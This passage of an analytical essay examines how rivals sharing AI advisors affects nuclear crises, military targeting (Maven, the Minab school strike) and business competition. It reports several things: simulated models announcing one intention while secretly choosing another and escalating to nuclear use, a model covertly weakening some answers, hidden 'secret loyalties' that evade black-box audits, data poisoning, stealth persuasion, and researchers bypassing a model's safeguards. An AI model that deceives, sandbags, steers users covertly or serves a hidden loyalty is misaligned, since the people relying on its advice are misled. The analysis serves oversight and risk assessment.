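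Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran the most detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

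At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. Simulated accidents also turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out war. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. The models had eight ways to make a concession and never used any.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, sometimes with a sudden nuclear escalation near the end that its opponents hadn't expected. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios could explain some of the change.

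Payne also matched each model against a copy of itself, which is the closest these simulations come to a shared advisor. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear stage on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. There was only one such game for each model, and the scenarios differed. But Payne used one of them, about a threatened alliance, with other pairings too:

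| Players | Highest level reached | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Tactical nuclear use | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Nuclear signalling | 40 turns |

A restrained advisor kept the peace here when both sides had it, but when only one side had it, the other took advantage. If that holds more generally, each government has a reason to switch to a more aggressive advisor, even though both would be safer if they kept the restrained one. Firms face a similar problem when each adopts the hiring algorithm, although both would do better if neither did.

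### What simulations can show about real leaders

In these simulations, the models make the decisions themselves. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, so a model would more likely write assessments or draft options for leaders. Leaders can ignore its advice, ask someone else or wait. They also have to live with the results. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may lack anything similar.

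The games also reward aggression more than real crises do. Each of Payne's games had a winner, and most ended in a knockout, whereas a real crisis can end with both sides claiming success. So we shouldn't read "95% of games" as a forecast of what would happen if governments used these models, which are also older than the best ones available now.

Simulations are better at revealing tendencies in a model's advice than at showing how a shared advisor affects leaders. If a simulation shows that the advice changes with the deadline, the language or the country named, a government can and should test its own system for the same tendency before relying on it. To measure the effect on leaders, researchers would have to run crisis exercises with experienced officials and randomly assign the two teams the same advisor, different advisors or none.

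### When both sides get the same wrong answer

Two sides can avoid war even if they share a mistaken estimate of who would win, because agreeing on the estimate matters more for peace than getting it right. If A's real chance of winning is 0.8 but both sides get an estimate of 0.55 from the advisor, they can still settle on a share for A between 0.45 and 0.65. A accepts this because it doesn't know it could have expected 0.7 from fighting.

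A mistake about what the other side will do is much more dangerous. In the standoff game, a state should press on if it is more than about 91% sure that its rival will hold back. Suppose an advisor usually tells states to hold back, but in 10% of crises it wrongly tells a state that its rival will almost certainly hold back. Both sides then press on and collide in 1% of crises if they have separate advisors that make this mistake independently, but in 10% if they share an advisor that makes the same mistake for both.

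It might not help much for rival governments to buy their AI advisors from different companies, since language models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. A single mediator advising both sides could avoid telling both to press on. Two separate copies of a model don't coordinate their advice this way, and telling a model that its partner is an identical copy has made little difference in experiments.

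Shared facts are most likely to calm a crisis when they can be checked and both sides want to know them. If a missile test goes wrong, a trusted advisor with access to both countries' radar data could confirm that it was an accident. In Payne's simulation, accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and nobody could confirm that they were accidents. The model responsible sometimes tried to benefit from looking reckless.

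Recognizing the danger of escalation may not be enough to prevent it. In one of Payne's games between two copies of Claude, one copy wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral. It then ordered a massive nuclear escalation on the grounds that backing down would encourage its rivals everywhere.

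## Military planning

To turn intelligence into a plan, a military staff works out where the enemy is, chooses what to attack, proposes ways to attack it and picks one. Software now helps with each step. If rival armed forces rely on similar software, each may be able to guess the other's plans, and a good plan can fail just because the enemy expected it.

### What the planning tools do

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. US forces have used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it works. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. A commander can then ask for a list of one type of target, such as missile batteries,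 ranked by importance. For each target, Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack it and suggests a route and weapons. After the strike, it processes the damage reports and produces a new list.

Planning a strike now takes minutes. It used to take hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Klare reports that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies instead. According to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*, the US government disclosed in a June 2026 legal brief that Elon Musk's model Grok is also in use.

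Other tools propose whole courses of action. In 2025 the US Air Force tested some of these in simulated battles, in three experiments called DASH. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account of the third experiment, written by Henley, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling or attacks on air defences. The tools worked out many combinations of route and support, taking account of fuel, timing and risk.

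A simulation can reveal a weakness in a plan only if its designers included whatever causes it. The DASH simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

### Why predictability costs more than in chess

Suppose an attacker can advance through one of two mountain passes. Getting through the first is worth 3, and getting through the second is worth 1. The defender can guard only one pass, and an attack on a guarded pass gains nothing. Each side must choose before seeing the other's choice.

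If the attacker takes the first pass with probability p, its average gain is:

- 1 − p if the defender guards the first pass
- 3p if the defender guards the second pass

The attacker does best by making these equal, which gives p = 1/4 and an average gain of 0.75. This is a mixed strategy, like the one for choosing chess openings. The attacker usually takes the less valuable pass because a sensible defender guards the more valuable one three-quarters of the time.

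Suppose both sides use the same advisor, and the defender can find out which pass it recommended to the attacker. The defender will guard that pass every time, and the attacker's gain will fall to zero. A chess player whose opening has been predicted usually loses only a small advantage and can still play good moves afterwards, but troops who march into a guarded pass may not get another chance.

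The defender might be able to learn the recommendation without stealing it, by describing the situation from the attacker's side to its own copy of the advisor and asking what to do. This works better when the advice depends on public facts, such as the terrain, than when it depends on the attacker's secrets. If the defender learns the recommendation one time in five and otherwise has to guess, the attacker's average gain is 0.6.

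### Would randomised advice help?

Random choice protects the attacker if the defender can't reproduce it. Suppose the advisor recommends taking the first pass with probability one quarter, and the attacker's staff then draw lots in private. The attacker still averages 0.75 even if the defender reads this advice. If the advisor makes the draw itself, the defender might reproduce it by running an identical copy of the advisor with the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

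The advisor also has to pick each option with the right probability. In the experiments described earlier, language models often repeated the same "unpredictable" answer unless someone told them to list the options and draw one at random. If an advisor picks the first pass 70% of the time, a defender who has tested it will always guard that pass, and the attacker will average only 0.3.

Commanders might not follow the draw, because three times out of four it would select the pass worth 1 over the pass worth 3. If the attack failed, they would have to tell an inquiry that they had chosen the route by lot. If a commander overrules half of the draws that favour the pass worth 1, the army takes the pass worth 3 62.5% of the time. A defender who knows this habit can hold the attacker's average gain to 0.375, half of what following the draw would give.

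Overruling a single draw does not lower the expected result if the defender is still mixing correctly, because both passes then yield 0.75. The harm comes from overruling draws habitually, in a pattern the enemy can learn. It is therefore hard to persuade any one commander to obey a particular draw. In laboratory games, people have been inconsistent about following recommended moves, even when they would not have to answer for the result.

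### Deception and poisoned data

Chess players can see every piece on the board, but armies hide their forces and use decoys. A planning tool may therefore be given false information and produce advice that suits the reported situation but not the real one.

Camouflage still hides many targets from targeting software. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. The same article cites Pentagon data from 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do better, but the enemy can also improve its camouflage.

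Decoys can make a program's recommendations worse even if it recognises objects as well as before. Suppose a program flags 90% of real missile launchers and 50% of decoys. If the enemy has 20 launchers and 20 decoys, the program flags 18 launchers and 10 decoys, so 36% of the flagged targets are fake. If the enemy adds 80 more decoys, that share rises to 74%.

A shared advisor makes deception easier to rehearse. An army with its own copy of the enemy's recognition software can try out decoys until it finds one that works, much as researchers found the ring attack by playing against a copy of KataGo.

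Data poisoning means planting false information in the data that a model learns from or consults. For example, someone might add mislabelled photographs to a training set so that the model ignores any vehicle with a certain marking. The model would still do well in tests on vehicles without the marking. If both sides used that model, both would be relying on a flawed system, but only the side that planted the flaw would know which marking to paint on its vehicles.

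Target data can also be wrong without any enemy interference, as the United States showed on the first day of the Iran war.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian authorities first reported 168 deaths and later revised the figure to 156.

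In March a preliminary US military inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike on the school, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). But the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

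The site had once been part of a military base, and the US target database still listed it as one. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

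The missing note only partly explains the strike, because the military also had warnings that its information was old. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen, CNN, July) reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

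Reports disagree about AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Klare says a preliminary assessment by Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, found that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had attributed the strike to old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.

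Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

Most of these accounts could be true at once. Software can recommend striking a school because the database lists it as a naval base, and officers can then approve the strike because they trust the recommendation. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but even if he is right, that person may not have checked the recommendation carefully.

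No public evidence shows whether a language model handled this target or whether anyone carried out the optional check of the underlying intelligence. We also don't know whether a slower staff without AI would have found the mistake. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

### How closely officers check the advice

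Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that human approval of targets could become a formality. The concern is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how often officers accept bad advice.

In the third DASH experiment, operators who were sceptical at first came to trust the tools more as they used them. One operator, Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust. She sensibly treated them as a starting point. But growing trust doesn't show that people still notice the mistakes. The Air Force could test this by inserting known errors into the recommendations and counting how many of them operators catch when given a minute, ten minutes or an hour.

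US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, which left little time for checking that day. Twenty officers working 12 hours each would have had about 14 minutes to review each of 1,000 targets. Staff may well have prepared many of the targets before the war, when they had more time. If so, the speed of the first day is a weaker excuse for failing to identify a school.

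Faster planning can also cause more mistakes in total, even if it lowers the error rate. Suppose a staff working by hand approves 200 targets, of which 1% are wrong. With AI it approves 1,000, of which 0.5% are wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets rises from two to five.

Officers made terrible mistakes under time pressure long before they had AI tools. O'Connor recalls that the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. AI could reduce that pressure by sorting information faster. But if both sides in a war have equally fast tools, neither gains an advantage, and both may feel they have to act before they have finished checking.

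### Few results to learn from

Chess engines can train on millions of games, but armies fight few wars, under conditions that keep changing, and often disagree about who won. Researchers would need about 200 comparable, independent cases to tell reliably whether an advisor's plans succeed 60% of the time or only half the time, and no country has fought that many comparable campaigns.

Individual strikes provide far more data, but mostly about whether a weapon hit its target. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. O'Connor reports that by July the head of Central Command had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory, and that leaders had confused such strikes with victory.

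The military can also fail to collect available evidence. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. According to CNN's sources, analysts completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike. The third, in which analysts examine all the intelligence and judge how the strike affected the wider mission, had not begun by early July. One US official said an independent investigation was meant to replace it. But CNN's sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see information from that investigation's interviews, although it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

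Officials may have political reasons to avoid such reviews, and a planning tool can't learn from failures they don't record. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment angered the White House, and the head of the agency that produced it later lost his job.

### The case for using the tools

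Despite these problems, planning tools may make fewer mistakes than the staff they assist. The Air Force reported these results from its 2025 experiments:

| Experiment | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Staff made decisions seven times faster with AI | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | About as accurate as people |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tools' plans were viable, against 48% of people's |

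Results improved markedly between the second and third experiments. After DASH 2, a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would still have to check whether all the plans were viable. An algorithm can usually be changed faster than a whole staff can be retrained. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

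The DASH 3 comparison probably overstates the tools' advantage, because it compares the best of them with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover the kind of scenario used in the experiment. Still, officers often face situations in war that they haven't trained for, and a gap of 49 percentage points is large. These results concern whether a plan is workable, not whether an enemy with the same tool would anticipate it.

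The tools also produce far more options than people do. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. This could make an army less predictable, since its commanders could choose at random from many workable plans. But nobody can read 300 plans in a crisis. If commanders look only at the software's top three, a rival with the same software can prepare for those.

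AI might also have prevented the Minab strike. Semafor reports that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Software could compare every target with recent images and public maps, and send any mismatch to a person. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom get features like this because they seldom ask for them. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has tightened its procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

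Such a check is useful only if it uses different information than the original recommendation did. A second program that consulted the same outdated database would also have classified the school as a naval base. Since the warnings about old data at Minab had no effect, commanders would also need a rule that stops a strike until someone resolves the mismatch.

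## Who controls the advisor and who gets the best version

A chess player can download the strongest engine for free and run it on a laptop. The programmers who wrote it can't see which positions the player analyses, switch it off or change its advice. Companies and governments that use general AI advisors have less control. The best models run on their developers' computers, some customers get better versions than others, and the developers keep their strongest models for themselves.

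### How far apart the available advisors are

The nearest equivalent to a free chess engine is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and closed models on a common index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

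How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on what researchers measure. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag at four months in May 2026, but at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions may leak into the training data. A company's own problems are more like a private test, so public scores may understate the gap it would notice.

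Few people could run the best open model at home. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", which means roughly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year. A rival who insists on a private machine like a chess player's may therefore be relying on a model several months to a year behind the best.

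Customers can't always buy the best closed model either. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Customers in the EU and UK have sometimes received models late or not at all, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by four American companies.

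### Models that developers keep to themselves

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mathematical results support this, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

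Developers have always used new models internally before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say this period usually lasts weeks or months, and lasted at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Model access for third parties* argues that these delays used to matter little, because each model was only slightly better than the last, but will probably get longer.

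The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the same. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he points out that the same delay creates a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. A three-month lead puts a developer ahead by a factor of 1.4 if ability doubles every six months, and by a factor of 4 if it doubles every six weeks. Patel also thinks developers will have less reason to release their best models, because preparing a public version takes effort they could put into building the next one.

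Patel proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. One objection is that some employees think the internal models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its own successor. But a company might accept the risk of using a model internally and not the risk of releasing it, because it can watch its own staff more closely than millions of strangers.

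According to Mills, some people would prefer developers to keep the best models and sell access only through products for particular fields. The developers would then decide which industries get the best advice, and could use a better advisor than they sell to compete with their own customers.

### What a larger budget buys

Rivals with the same model can still differ in how much they use it. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, estimates that one research run at a leading laboratory uses 31 million tokens (short pieces of text) in 36 hours. A customer on a $200 monthly plan can use at most about 3 million in that time.

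That tenfold difference is cheap to remove. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 31 million tokens would cost about $1,240. A street trader can't afford that every few days, but any large company or foreign ministry can. There would be a big difference between two large rivals only if one ran thousands of such jobs at once.

Extra computing power brings diminishing returns in chess, but we don't know whether the same is true of strategic advice. A company or government can't buy a model that its developer won't sell, however much it can spend, so unequal access is probably a greater risk for two rich rivals than unequal spending.

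### When a small gap decides a contest

A better engine or faster machine gives a chess player an edge only until the opponent gets one too. The player can win before then only if the opponent's errors exceed the draw margin. Edwards won this way against Lobanov, but AlphaZero drew most of its games against a weaker Stockfish. A short-lived edge is most valuable when the result is permanent, such as a title that the player keeps after everyone else has the same engine.

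Suppose a delivery firm's better advisor cuts its costs by $2 a parcel, and its rival gets equally good advice 93 days later. At 10,000 parcels a day, the firm gains about $1.9 million before the rival catches up. If the advisor instead finds a drug compound that the firm can patent, a one-day lead could secure twenty years of protected sales. Signing a treaty or destroying an enemy's air defences can also turn a brief lead into a lasting advantage.

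In some contests the weaker advisor is already good enough. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with a better model would still be vulnerable unless they delivered the fixes faster.

Nobody can convert Raschka's 31-point gap into a chance of winning a negotiation, so rivals can't easily tell how serious a three-month lag is.

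### Seeing clients' plans

A company that asks an online advisor whether to buy a competitor reveals to the advisor's owner that it is considering the purchase. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that automated classifiers check conversations for dangerous cybersecurity requests as they happen, and that Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant patterns.

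These checks are for safety and aren't evidence that Anthropic reads its clients' business plans. But an owner that can screen requests can also see them, and a foreign ministry has to consider what the owner's government would count as misuse.

An advisor's owner with clients on both sides of a contest could decide the outcome by leaking one side's answer to the other, for example by telling a defender which mountain pass to guard. Even the number of questions a client asks could be revealing, for instance if a bank suddenly asked hundreds about one small company.

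### Withdrawing the advisor

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government placed both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after 19 days.

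The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says its tests showed that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but its clients lost the service whether or not the government was right.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, so few clients can have come to depend on it. The damage could have been much worse if they had relied on it for longer. A company that had dismissed its analysts a year earlier would have had nobody to take over the model's work.

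When all the rivals in a contest lose the same advisor, none gains an advantage unless some get it back first. After this withdrawal, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners four days later. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) sums up the message as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

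Buying from another American company wouldn't have removed the risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's "voluntary" framework for new models has become a licensing system in practice.

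### Shaping the advice

Fable 5 could also deliberately weaken its answers to requests for help with advanced AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this restriction in a 319-page safety document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

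Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break its rules. But it also develops AI, so the restriction weakened the advice it gave to potential competitors. The restriction affected three requests in 10,000, so a client measuring the model's average quality would have been unlikely to notice.

An owner might instead try to change what clients believe. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever it could bring up the subject naturally. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a vote. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

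The covert version had few chances to work. The researchers had told the chatbot to make its point in passing, at most once per conversation. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect among them was still small, about 0.057 standard deviations.

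A strategic advisor has many more chances, because clients bring it the decisions that its owner might want to influence. In another test, closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

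AI can also be more persuasive than experienced people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), it changed attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than 19 professional canvassers did. Business clients may be harder to persuade than the study's participants, since they have money at stake and figures to check. The advisor's owner could avoid this problem by steering only close decisions. If two suppliers are about equally good, the advisor can always recommend the owner's partner without its advice looking wrong.

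A model could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden objective that favours one person or organisation and takes effect only under a private condition. For example, it might give slightly worse advice to anyone negotiating with a certain company. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who question a model without looking inside it can miss a narrow loyalty of this kind. The finding does not show that any commercial model has one.

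The loyalty is hard to detect partly because very few questions may trigger it. If one question in 10,000 does, an auditor who asks 1,000 random questions has less than a 10% chance of triggering it. A single slanted answer would also look like an ordinary mistake. In the study's easiest condition, the auditor knew whom the model favoured, which a real client wouldn't.

### Remedies and their costs

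Depending on one owner is a different problem from making the same mistakes as everyone else. If ten rivals download the same open model, no owner can cut them off, but all ten still share its blind spots. The table compares the main remedies.

| Remedy | Reduces dependence on one owner | Reduces correlated error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Yes, mainly against withdrawal | A little | More owners see the client's plans |
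| Open model on the client's own machines | Yes | Not if rivals run the same one | Older advice and expensive hardware |
| Private fine-tuning | Only on a model the client controls | Partly | Good data and skilled staff |
| Independent audits | Partly, by exposing steering | Partly, if developers fix the flaws | Deep access to the model |
| Confidentiality guarantees | Only against misuse of plans | No | Hard for the client to verify |
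| People able to work unaided | Yes | Yes, if they judge independently | Salaries, practice and slower work |

A second supplier helps in an outage only if the same event doesn't stop both. If each is unavailable 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, a client loses both 0.25% of the time. If one government can restrict both at once, the figure could be close to 5%. A second supplier in another country therefore offers better protection against outages, but less against mistakes that models from different companies share.

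Running an open model privately stops its developer from seeing a client's questions or suddenly withdrawing the model. If the client rents the computers, the company that owns them could still cut the client off. The developer could also have built a loyalty into the model before publishing it, and downloading the model wouldn't remove that loyalty. A client can limit the loss in quality by using the private model only for its most sensitive questions.

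Open models also create risks for other people, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a copy that someone has downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received.

Private fine-tuning means training a model further on a client's own data. This can correct mistakes that the data reveal, such as an error about local customers, and rivals won't have the same correction. It probably won't fix errors on subjects the data don't cover. A client that fine-tunes a closed model on the model owner's computers hands over its data and becomes more dependent on the owner.

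Auditors would have a better chance of finding hidden steering if they could examine the model's training and internal workings. Disclosure can also be effective. Critics learned about Fable 5's hidden restriction by reading Anthropic's own document, and the company changed its policy within about a day. A published audit can reduce correlated error by warning every client about the same flaw.

Guarantees of confidentiality are cheaper, and Axios reports that Anthropic added new privacy safeguards for business users in September 2026. But clients have to trust the owner to keep them, and complete secrecy would conflict with screening for misuse. Guarantees of confidentiality also don't protect clients from having their access withdrawn or getting bad advice.

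Keeping people able to work without the advisor is the only remedy here that can clearly help with both problems. They could keep a company running during an outage and might catch an error that every available model makes. For this to work, they have to reach their own view before reading the advice, as Morse does with KataGo, and regularly make real decisions without it. Classical chess gives players that practice in every game. A company would have to pay for this practice and would probably make some worse decisions because of it, while a rival that relied entirely on the advisor would save the money.
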